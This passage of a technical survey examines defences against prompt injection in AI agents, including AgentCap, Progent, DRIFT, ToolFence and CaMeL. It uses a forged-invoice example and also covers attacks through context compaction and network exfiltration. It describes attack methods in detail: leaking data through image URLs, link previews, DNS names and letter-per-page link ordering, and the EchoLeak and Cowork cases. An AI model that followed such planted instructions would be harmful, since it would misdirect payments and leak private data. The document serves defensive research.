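In the invoice example, the manager never typed an account number, so the result depends on the firm's records. If the only copies are in emails, AgentCap should refuse both the real supplier's number and the false one. If the firm has a supplier record and marks it as trusted, AgentCap accepts the real number, and the record is in effect a list of confirmed accounts.

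AgentCap adds several other conditions. In the sample policy, the agent must have permission to look up the balance before it may send money, and it must state a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill. The model supplies the purpose, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat it as proof of good intent. If the call meets every condition, AgentCap issues a signed token that is valid for one payment within 30 seconds. A separate program checks the token before running the call.

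Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work and 949 attack cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, and they added 51 ordinary cases to it.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
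| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The last column amounts to a net loss of three to seven tasks in each test. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so some of that could be chance. The loss might also be larger in practice. They wrote the policies before the tests and did not adjust them afterwards, but they worked from descriptions of the same tasks the agent would have to do. A firm usually knows less about what its staff will ask for.

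Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used an argument that the policy had not marked as important, or a field whose source nobody had labelled. AgentCap enforced the policy correctly in these cases, but the policy was incomplete.

The trust score that AgentCap gives each agent could backfire. It starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after each refusal, and the sample policy requires at least 0.8 to send money. Under those settings, one refused call would lower the score to 0.56, and by the published formula the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again. A stranger who could provoke a single refusal might delay the firm's invoice payments for some time.

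### Choosing the smallest permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, works at the coarser level of OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it and prompts the user to approve any new ones. It then checks each call against the approved scopes. The agent never holds the user's real credentials, so it cannot get approval for one plan and then use them for another.

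Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting needs a broader permission, so MiniScope has to prompt the user for approval, which the user can refuse. In this example, however, a single prompt covers both sending and deleting, so refusing it stops the task and the legitimate reply is not sent.

MiniScope would not catch the false account number. Once the user has approved payments, that permission covers a payment to a stranger as well as one to the supplier. Zhu and colleagues say they do not guarantee protection against the same tool being called with different arguments, and suggest finer checks as an extension. They kept the permissions coarse because they expected people to stop reading the requests if the system asked about every detail.

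In tests with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The tests did not measure how many attacks succeeded or how many tasks the agent completed, so the results are not enough to compare MiniScope's drawbacks with AgentCap's. The method also revealed that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when the tools it offered needed only 32.

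Some tasks also have no single smallest permission. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of Google's resource-based tasks had no single smallest permission, because two or more choices were sufficient and each allowed something that the others did not.

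One of Xu's examples is an agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data service. One permission covers 286 operations, some of which can change data. Another covers 565, all read-only. MiniScope's solver counts operations, so it treats the first permission as smaller, but a firm worried about damage to its data would probably prefer the second. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

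### When a new supplier sends an invoice

Nobody can write a complete list of confirmed accounts in advance, because firms take on new suppliers and old suppliers really do change banks. If a gate blocks every payment to an unlisted account, it will annoy people and they will turn it off.

There is some evidence that strict lists stop agents from completing some legitimate tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task. Progent often restricted arguments to the values it predicted from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for AgentCap.

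How much this matters depends on the tool. A web research assistant needs to visit many unfamiliar sites, so a fixed list would make it nearly useless. A small firm, however, may add only a few suppliers a year. Refusing the first payment to each one means a phone call and perhaps a day's delay, while money sent to a thief may never come back. The gate can also hold the payment until a person decides, instead of refusing it.

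Relying on trusted sources does not remove the difficulty, because a new supplier's account number usually arrives by email too. Under the no-widening rule, someone other than the assistant has to confirm the number by another route and add it to the records.

### Permitted payments that still do harm

A gate like ScopeGate checks each call separately. If the paper supplier's invoice is for $90 and the assistant pays $900, the payment goes through because the account is on the list and the amount is under the ceiling. Twenty payments of $900 would also go through, as long as each had a key. AgentCap's tokens allow one payment each, but the sample grant doesn't limit how many tokens the agent may request. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and named limiting the combined effect of individually permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

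A firm can partly solve this for payments. The gate can keep a running total for each supplier, or compare every payment with an order and a delivery record. It would then check whether the firm owes this amount, which is a better check than whether the supplier may receive money at all. But somebody has to keep those records accurate, and many tasks have no equivalent. For example, there is no record against which a gate could check whether an email to a customer is wise.

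The gate also doesn't control what the assistant tells people. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were meant only to change the agent's written answer, so there was no tool call to refuse. Suppose a planted email leads the assistant to tell the manager that the paper supplier has changed banks and that the new details look genuine. The manager believes it and adds the account to the confirmed list. The next payment then passes every stage of the gate and goes to the stranger.

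## Whose words may set the policy

A gate enforces whatever policy it has, so somebody has to decide what goes into the policy. Mellafe Zuvic required the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation and contain nothing from a model's output. In practice, the firm writes the policy in advance, as it did with its list of confirmed accounts.

A permanent policy suits an assistant whose main job is paying suppliers, but not one that does whatever the staff ask. The assistant needs its email tool to send a customer an update. But when it summarises unread mail, instructions planted in a message could make it use the same tool to send the firm's correspondence to a stranger. A permanent policy has to allow sending in both cases or in neither. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Progent* to argue that the policy should change with the task. Nobody will write a new policy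 by hand for every request, so they have a language model write it.

Under Mellafe Zuvic's rule, no gate should use such a policy. The model might misjudge what the task needs, and if it has read planted text, whoever planted it might in effect write part of the policy.

### Progent's policy for each task

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay October's invoice from the paper supplier. Progent does the following:

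1. Before any tool runs, a model reads the request and the list of tools. It writes rules that allow or forbid each tool depending on its arguments. No stranger's text has reached the model yet.
2. An ordinary program checks each tool call against the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that matches no rule. The agent receives the reason, so it can try something else.
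3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It does not see the call's result, so text planted there cannot affect this decision.
4. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect. Otherwise it needs approval.

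The last step applies the no-widening rule to the policy. Progent automatically replaces a policy only if the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows.

Approval can come from a person, from fixed rules for particular tools, or from a setting that approves everything. Shi and colleagues used the approve-everything setting for their main results, to represent a careless user. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

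These good figures show how well a model wrote policies even after reading text that might have been planted. They are not evidence for the solver's guarantee, because every widening was accepted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed widening, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little to do. Keeping the first policy for the whole task let 2.5% of attacks succeed, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before the agent had read anything.

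Even the solver may not stop the false invoice. The manager did not give an account number, so the first policy may allow a payment to any account. If the agent then reads the false invoice, the model may propose restricting payments to the invoice's account number. Because this narrows the policy, Progent applies it without asking anyone. The stranger has gained no new permission, but the assistant can now pay only the stranger's account.

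A firm can avoid this by combining the two approaches. Progent also accepts fixed rules written by people, and the model cannot override them to allow a call they forbid. The firm could forbid payments to accounts outside its confirmed list and let the model decide which of the remaining calls a task needs. The model might still block a legitimate payment or permit an unnecessary one, but it could not permit a payment to an account outside the list.

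### Permissions that grow during a task

Some requests do not contain enough information to write a full policy. The manager might ask the assistant to do everything on a colleague's to-do list, which arrived by email. At first, the policy can allow the assistant only to open the list. Later permissions depend on what the list contains, which could include a planted instruction.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) suggests distinguishing tool outputs that fill in a detail of an authorised action from those that add something the user has not authorised. If the user asks for the quarterly report to go to Alice, a search result may supply the name of the file, but a line in the report asking for a copy to go to somebody else adds a recipient. The account number in the invoice is harder to classify, because it fills in a detail that the manager left out but also decides who gets the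 money.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses models to make these decisions. One model reads only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete it, with a checklist for the arguments. If the agent departs from this sequence only to read data, DRIFT allows it. If the agent tries to change data or contact someone, another model judges whether the action fits the request. If it does, DRIFT adds the action to the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user to approve it. DRIFT also uses a model to find instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, and a program then removes them.

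*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a model to turn the user's request into capabilities. Each specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it and where the sensitive arguments must come from. A recipient, for example, might have to match one in the request or come from a particular field of a particular tool's output. An ordinary program checks every call against these conditions. If the agent needs a capability it lacks, a separate model judges whether the task requires it. If that model approves, ToolFence issues a capability for the exact arguments proposed, and the agent must make the call again, which has to pass the same checks.

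Both designs break the no-widening rule, because a model's output can add to the agent's authority. In return, the agents finish more work:

| System and test | Tasks completed, fixed permissions | Tasks completed, growing permissions | Successful attacks, fixed permissions | Successful attacks, growing permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRIFT without its filter, AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 43.2% | 58.5% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
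| ToolFence, ASB, Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 44.3% | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The task figures for DRIFT were measured without attacks and those for ToolFence under attack, so the rows are not comparable. An undefended agent completed 63.6% of the tasks in the DRIFT test, so letting permissions grow recovered about three quarters of the drop in task completion under the fixed plan. Fixed plans did about as well as growing permissions on tasks of one or two steps, but much worse on longer tasks.

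With its filter, DRIFT let through only 1.4% of attacks. But the filter is a model used to detect planted instructions, the kind of defence that Nasr and colleagues repeatedly defeated. Li and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at the filter, one written by hand and one produced by an automated search, and the attack success rate stayed at about 2%. That is encouraging, but they put much less effort into their attacks than Nasr and colleagues did.

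ToolFence's weakest results were on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the attacker spreads planted text across several records that the agent reads during a long task. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. No other defence that Li, Cao and Xiao tested did better on this benchmark. They attribute some of ToolFence's failures to the judging model, which can approve permissions that are too broad when the planted records make a harmful action look like a necessary step. The no-widening rule is meant to remove this risk.

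Nearly half of ToolFence's protection on ASB came from its argument checks. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed them, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, compared with 45.4% without any defence. Those checks might still pass the false invoice. If the capability requires the account number to come from the mail search, a number in a stranger's email meets that condition as long as the search returned that email.

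### CaMeL and the labels on values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the model that plans the task away from anything a stranger wrote. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how the parts fit together. For the invoice, they would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and writes a short Python program. The program searches the mail, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
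2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, starts to run the plan and fetches the emails.
3. A second model reads the emails and extracts the account number. It cannot call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores the number in a variable, with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. When the plan reaches the payment, the interpreter passes the proposed call and the labels to a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call.

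A planted instruction may mislead the model that reads the emails, but that model cannot add a step to the plan. It can only put a wrong value in a variable, which CaMeL's labels are meant to deal with. If the firm's policy allows payments only to accounts from its own records, the interpreter refuses an account number labelled as coming from an email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL prevents, although this requires a policy that covers recipients.

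The labels are a form of provenance. Rajani and colleagues' full version is awkward to apply to a model that has read a stranger's email, but CaMeL's planning model never reads the email. Its interpreter moves the values around and can record which ones came from the email.

CaMeL also satisfies Mellafe Zuvic's rule, at least in the version that Li and colleagues describe. A model writes the plan, but people write the security policies that the plan has to pass.

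Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of completed tasks comparatively modest. Groups that compared CaMeL with their own systems found a larger loss. In the DRIFT tests with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 35.4% of its tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% when undefended. In the ToolFence tests without attacks, completion fell from 66.3% to 43.1% with Qwen3-max and from 59.8% to 37.1% with Llama 3.3 70B.

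Both groups had an interest in a rival system, so they had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. The choice of model probably matters too, because the planning model has to write a correct program before seeing any of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. None of these tests used a leading 2026 model, so CaMeL may now reduce task completion by less than they suggest.

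It is also slow. Li, Cao and Xiao measured 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence. Li and colleagues found that it used about seven times as much text.

A planner that never reads a to-do list cannot write a program to carry out the tasks on it, and better models will not change that. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks. The other defences also did badly there, though DRIFT had the best balance of completed tasks and blocked attacks.

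### FIDES and the labels on sources

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data. According to Shi and colleagues, it tracks an *integrity* label and a *confidentiality* label as the agent works. Integrity is how far to trust the data, and confidentiality is who may see it. In systems of this kind, a result drawn from several inputs normally takes the most restrictive of their labels.

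Integrity and confidentiality labels address different harms. A payment tool that accepts only high-integrity account numbers would reject one from a stranger's email. A mail tool that enforces confidentiality labels would not send the firm's customer list to an outsider, even if the list was accurate.

Shi and colleagues identify the need to label each data source in advance as a drawback. This is difficult for a mailbox, which holds messages from both the real supplier and strangers. If the firm labels all its mail as trusted, the false invoice gets through, but if it labels all of it as untrusted, the assistant cannot pay an account that it knows only from an email. The firm could label each sender separately, but it would then need a reliable way to identify the sender.

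### When a summary replaces the request

Progent, DRIFT and ToolFence all derive permissions from the user's request, so they depend on correctly identifying the user's words. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction, an ordinary feature of long sessions, can undermine this.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a session approaches the limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Eight other harnesses contain code that does the same.

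Progent reads the user's request from that position. After a compaction, the position holds a model-written summary of the whole session, including what the agent read in documents. Even if the summary is accurate and the policy follows from it correctly, the policy can permit something that only a stranger asked for.

Fei and colleagues tested this with a rent payment:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
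2. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number as plain data, with no instruction to the agent.
3. The harness compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent, and a model writes a new policy.

When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote it from the same summaries, this happened in 59% of cases. It never happened when either model worked from the user's own messages. The summary had recorded the two account numbers next to each other, and the policy-writing model could not determine that only one had come from the user.

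Fei and colleagues also ran an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini under policies written from the summaries. The agent completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

As supplied, Progent writes its first policy once per session, and they had changed it to write a new one for each request. The summary could not have influenced a policy fixed at the start, but such a policy would have been little use in a long session. In a separate test without attacks, agents completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

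The summary's position made a large difference. In one set of banking tests, a summary in the user's position led to wider permissions in 21 of 30 cases, and 16 of the policies named the attacker's account. When Fei and colleagues supplied the same kind of summary as a tool result, none of the 28 policies changed.

The summarising model can help by marking suspicious text. When the planted text contained instructions, two newer models marked it in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. Adding one sentence that described an account number as a possible injection reduced the share of policies naming it from 61% to 39%. But in the rent test, where the notice contained only data, the models marked the attacker's account in just 30 of 319 summaries.

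Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary does not reliably help either. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that omitted it, 78 still allowed a transfer to the attacker's account because they did not restrict the recipient.

The other designs were less exposed. DRIFT filters tool results before they reach the summary, and its permissions expanded in one of 20 episodes. CaMeL attaches authority to values instead of taking it from the latest user message, and attackers achieved their goal in three of 36 episodes.

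### A limit on judging records by their text

Fei and colleagues proved that no model, including a better summarising model, can completely solve the problem by examining text alone.

Suppose that an authoriser receives some text containing a record, such as an invoice, and has no information about who wrote it. Let *g* be the probability that it accepts a genuine record and *f* the probability that it accepts a forged one. The *statistical distance* *D* measures how different genuine and forged texts are. To find it, take any group of possible texts and compare how likely a genuine text is to fall in the group with how likely a forged one is. *D* is the largest difference that any choice of group can give. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are equally likely to take every form, and 1 if they never overlap. The bound is

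*g* − *f* ≤ *D*

The proof relies on the authoriser seeing only the text, which makes it equally likely to accept a particular text whether the supplier or a thief wrote it. The overall acceptance rates can differ only because some texts are more common among genuine records than among forged ones, and *D* limits the size of this difference.

Suppose *D* is 0.10 and the firm wants to accept 95% of genuine invoices. Then 0.95 − *f* can be at most 0.10, so *f* must be at least 0.85, which means the firm must also accept at least 85% of forged invoices. If it wanted to accept no more than 5% of forgeries, it could accept at most 15% of genuine invoices, and no business could work with either arrangement.

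An authoriser could reach this bound, but it would need the exact probability that each text is genuine or forged, so real authorisers will usually do worse.

This explains why planted instructions are easier to detect than planted data. Real invoices do not contain instructions for the software that reads them, so an invoice that does is easy to distinguish. A thief who plants only false data can copy the supplier's layout and wording, bringing the distance between the fake and real invoices close to zero. The same limit applies to the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, if their only input is the text. A list of confirmed accounts avoids the limit by adding information from outside the text, namely that someone at the firm has checked the account number.

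### Authenticating the user's messages

Fei and colleagues' repair gives different text to the agent and to the model that writes the policy. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy-writing model receives only what the user said. It works in three steps:

1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a *message authentication code*, a short value calculated from the message with a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for a different message.
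2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the user's messages word for word and adds a code for the whole list in order.
3. Before a model writes a policy, a gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. If everything matches, it releases the list. If anything is wrong, the agent gets an empty policy, which permits no calls.

The checks on the whole list are necessary because an attacker can misuse genuine messages without forging any. Suppose the manager writes "pay the deposit" and later "cancel that". Without these checks, an attacker could remove the second message so that the deposit is still paid, or repeat an old payment request. Fei and colleagues proved that removing any one of the checks lets some attack through.

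They ran the repair on 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Attacker actions completed | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
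| Request, without compaction | Full transcript | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got through the gate also succeeded without compaction, so the gate did not introduce it. With only 40 episodes, the zeros do not rule out a small failure rate. If one attack in 15 worked and the episodes were independent, the chance of seeing none would still be about 6%. Fei and colleagues also tried eight kinds of attack on the gate itself, in 608 trials. None got the attacker's text to the policy-writing model or removed a user message without the gate detecting it. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

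OpenAI made a simpler change to Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews risky actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and within a single running program it passed on the same text as their gate. The filter failed when the session was stored in a file that the agent could edit, because an attacker could then insert records labelled as user messages. A project instruction file that the harness reloads in a later session allows a similar attack. Fei and colleagues think the codes are unnecessary if the harness keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent cannot write.

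The gate establishes what the user said, which is enough only if the user named the account rather than leaving it to a document. If the manager asks the assistant to pay the rent as the notice says, the manager's words are authentic, but the account number still comes from the notice. The bound applies again, because the authoriser has to tell a genuine notice from a forged one by their text. Fei and colleagues tested such requests with GPT-5.5 writing the policy from the user's own messages, and 8 of 80 policies allowed payment to the attacker's account.

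They suggest authenticating the document's source, for example by having tools sign their output. The firm would have to decide field by field what a signature establishes. It could reasonably take an account number from a signed entry in its supplier records, but a signed result from the mail search would establish only that the email was in the mailbox.

Authentication also cannot protect a user who has already been deceived. Text that the manager copies from an email into a request counts as the manager's own. In a test of how narrowly ToolFence should limit its permissions, the strictest setting allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

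## Network requests: where they go and what they carry

Most of the checks so far have protected the firm's payments. The invoice assistant can also fetch web pages. Although it only reads these pages, it has to send a request to another computer to get them, and a misled assistant can do harm with that request alone.

Suppose a stranger's email contains a link labelled as an invoice. The link leads to the firm's own accounts server, which answers any machine on the office network without a password. The stranger cannot reach that server from the internet, but the assistant runs on a machine in the firm's office and can. Getting the assistant to open the link is *server-side request forgery*, a confused-deputy attack in which the deputy's authority comes from its position on a network. The reply goes to the assistant, so the stranger gains nothing yet unless the request itself changed something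 on the server.

The link could instead lead to the stranger's website and carry the firm's data. Everything after the site's name in a web address goes to the site as part of the request, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. If the email gets the assistant to add the firm's bank balance to the end of the link's address and open it, the stranger can read the balance in the log. A request that uploads a file or submits a form also has a body, which can hold much more.

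A request can also use a credential. Suppose the firm keeps its books with an online accounting service, and the harness attaches the firm's access key to every request that goes there. A stranger might then get a bill approved without seeing the key, by planting an email that prompts the assistant to send the request.

A list of approved sites would keep the assistant away from the stranger's website, but it would not protect the firm's books, because the accounting service has to be on the list.

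### Images and link previews

An authorisation gate checks tool calls, but an agent's answer can cause a network request without a tool call. Many chat programs let a model include an image in its answer by giving the image's address, and they fetch the image automatically when they display the answer. If planted text leads the model to put private data in that address, the data leaves as soon as the answer appears on the manager's screen.

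Link previews have the same effect. Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show a title and a picture. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, described how a chatbot with access to private data could leak it by posting a link. He passed on a fix, which is for the program that posts to Slack to turn off previews for its own messages. PromptArmor, a security company, has since found the problem in agents used through messaging apps, including OpenClaw on Telegram with default settings.

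The best-known case is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using the mail and files an employee can open. Researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside could make Copilot leak some of this material without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the checks that failed:

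- A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address for anyone who asked.

The Teams service was also a confused deputy. The browser's short list included this service, which could reach the whole web, so the list effectively allowed requests to any site.

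Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked form of link from outside content. They also suggest fetching images through a proxy that accepts only signed addresses with an expiry time. That would help only if the signing program did not sign whatever the model wrote. Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts and ran no experiments, so their assessment of which repairs would have worked is theoretical.

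In June 2026, after one route had been repaired, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory about another flaw through which an outsider could obtain data from Copilot. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* attributes this vulnerability to a timing flaw in how Copilot displayed an answer that was still arriving.

### No way out except through the proxy

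A more general defence is to send every request through a *proxy*, a separate program that makes network connections on the agent's behalf and can refuse them. This helps only if the agent has no other way to reach the network. Anthropic says that sandboxed shell commands in Claude Code, its coding agent, have no direct internet connection and can reach only a proxy outside the sandbox. The experimental sandboxes described in Docker's *Network policies* also send web traffic through a proxy and block other kinds of connection.

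Developers need to check what such a boundary covers. Anthropic states that the Claude Code sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit Claude's web-fetching tool, and tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

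Default network access can differ even within one company. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, containers that OpenAI hosts for its shell tool have no outbound access until an administrator lists allowed domains. The sandboxes OpenAI hosts for agent sessions allow all outbound access unless the developer or a template restricts it.

A firm's own proxy may also miss requests from an agent hosted by a provider. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which a crafted email made a hosted research agent send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request left from the provider's servers, so the firm's monitoring might not have recorded it. The provider therefore has to enforce the limits on a hosted agent's requests.

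### What the proxy checks

The proxy should refuse any host not on its list, so an empty list should block every host. The restricted mode of OpenAI's agent sandboxes accepts up to 100 exact host names, and each subdomain needs its own entry. A session started from a saved template can narrow the template's network policy but cannot broaden it, which fits the no-widening rule.

The owner of a host name controls where requests to it go, because a computer first looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address the owner has chosen. A stranger can therefore register an ordinary-looking name and point it at the private address of the firm's accounts server. This matters most for an assistant that is allowed to visit much of the web, since nobody can vet every name. The proxy should also check the numerical address and refuse requests to addresses reserved for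 private networks. Reddy and Gujral recommend this check and also recommend refusing links that contain a numerical address instead of a name.

The proxy has to repeat these checks for every redirect. A site can answer a request by sending the client to another address, so a link that starts at an approved site may end at the accounts server or the stranger's website. In OpenAI's restricted mode, a redirect's destination needs its own entry on the list.

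Name lookups need control too, because the owner of a domain name can change the answer between one lookup and the next. If the proxy looks up a name once to check it and again to connect, it may approve a harmless address and then connect to an internal one. This attack is called *DNS rebinding*. The proxy can prevent it by looking up the name once and connecting to the address that passed the check.

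A DNS lookup can leak data even if no connection follows. DNS sends a query for a name to a server that the domain's owner runs, so private data placed in the first part of the name reaches the owner. The sandbox should therefore have no lookup service of its own, and the proxy should look up a name only after approving it.

Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks requests based on the host name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. This may permit *domain fronting*, in which the visible name belongs to an allowed site but the encrypted request is for a different site on the same hosting provider. A firm can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy will have access to every password and document passing through it.

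### Credentials that the agent never holds

The proxy can also add the firm's credentials to requests. With OpenAI's shell tool, the model and its commands receive only a placeholder for a key. A separate program holds the real key and substitutes it when the request goes to an approved destination. This keeps the key out of the model's text, just as the harness kept payment capabilities out of it.

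The assistant still writes the rest of the request. An author at the security company Sophos warns in SC Media that a misled agent could make a general-purpose proxy send the key to an attacker's server. Tying the key to one domain prevents that, but the assistant could still approve a bill at the accounting service, because that request goes to the right domain with the right key.

The proxy therefore has to limit which account and operation a request can use, as well as which domain it can reach. The Sophos author calls this a *sealed tool endpoint*. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few parameters, and a separate program writes the request. The firm could provide a tool that lists unpaid bills in its own account, but none that approves them. The author found no single project that supplied the whole arrangement, so for now a firm would have to assemble it.

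A cruder limit is easier to set up. *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode in OpenAI's coding agent that blocks request bodies and calls that change data, even to allowed domains. The agent can still read from those domains, so it can still send data out in a URL.

### An allowed host and a stranger's account

Keeping the firm's credentials away from the agent does not help if attackers supply their own. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, limited its outbound traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that planted text could include the attacker's API key and get Claude to use it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account (Willison, 2026).

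The proxy confirmed that the destination was on its list but did not check which account the request used. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the token issued for the current session, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The new proxy also blocks certain headers that would make the server fetch material itself. InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it.

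The same problem affects any service where strangers can open accounts, including most file storage and code hosting services and probably the firm's accounting service. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data leak. OpenAI advises developers to allow only domains that attackers cannot use to receive data, but a sample configuration in the same documentation allows github.com. The advice is sound, but a coding agent that could not reach GitHub would be much less useful.

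### Which links an agent may open

A fixed list of allowed sites does not suit web research, so OpenAI checks each exact address that ChatGPT tries to open against an index of public addresses. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index. ChatGPT can open an indexed address automatically, because it was published independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data. Otherwise, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning.

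OpenAI says it doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through the warnings. The rule protects only against data being sent out in the URL, so a page that passes can still contain planted instructions or a false account number.

Some evidence suggests that a check at this point is necessary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, with instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

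According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude cannot open an address it has composed, only one that has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. The tool also used to follow links on pages it had fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this by building a site with a separate link for each letter and getting Claude to spell out private information by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer, although Claude had composed none of the addresses. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages. As a result, an assistant that opens a supplier's home page cannot go on to an invoice linked there unless the address also turns up in a search or the user supplies it.

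Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that OpenAI's rule leaves a similar gap. Anyone whose website has 36 indexed pages can assign one to each letter and digit, then read the data from the order in which an agent requests them.

### How much a choice of links can reveal

Such leaks have a limit. Suppose the agent may choose freely among *N* addresses and can vary nothing else about the request. A series of *k* requests can then take *N*^*k* different forms, so someone who sees all of them learns at most

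log₂(*N*^*k*) = *k* log₂ *N* bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 1,024 addresses, each request carries at most 10 bits, and 100 requests carry at most 1,000. An attacker usually sees only the requests to their own site, so only those addresses count towards *N*.

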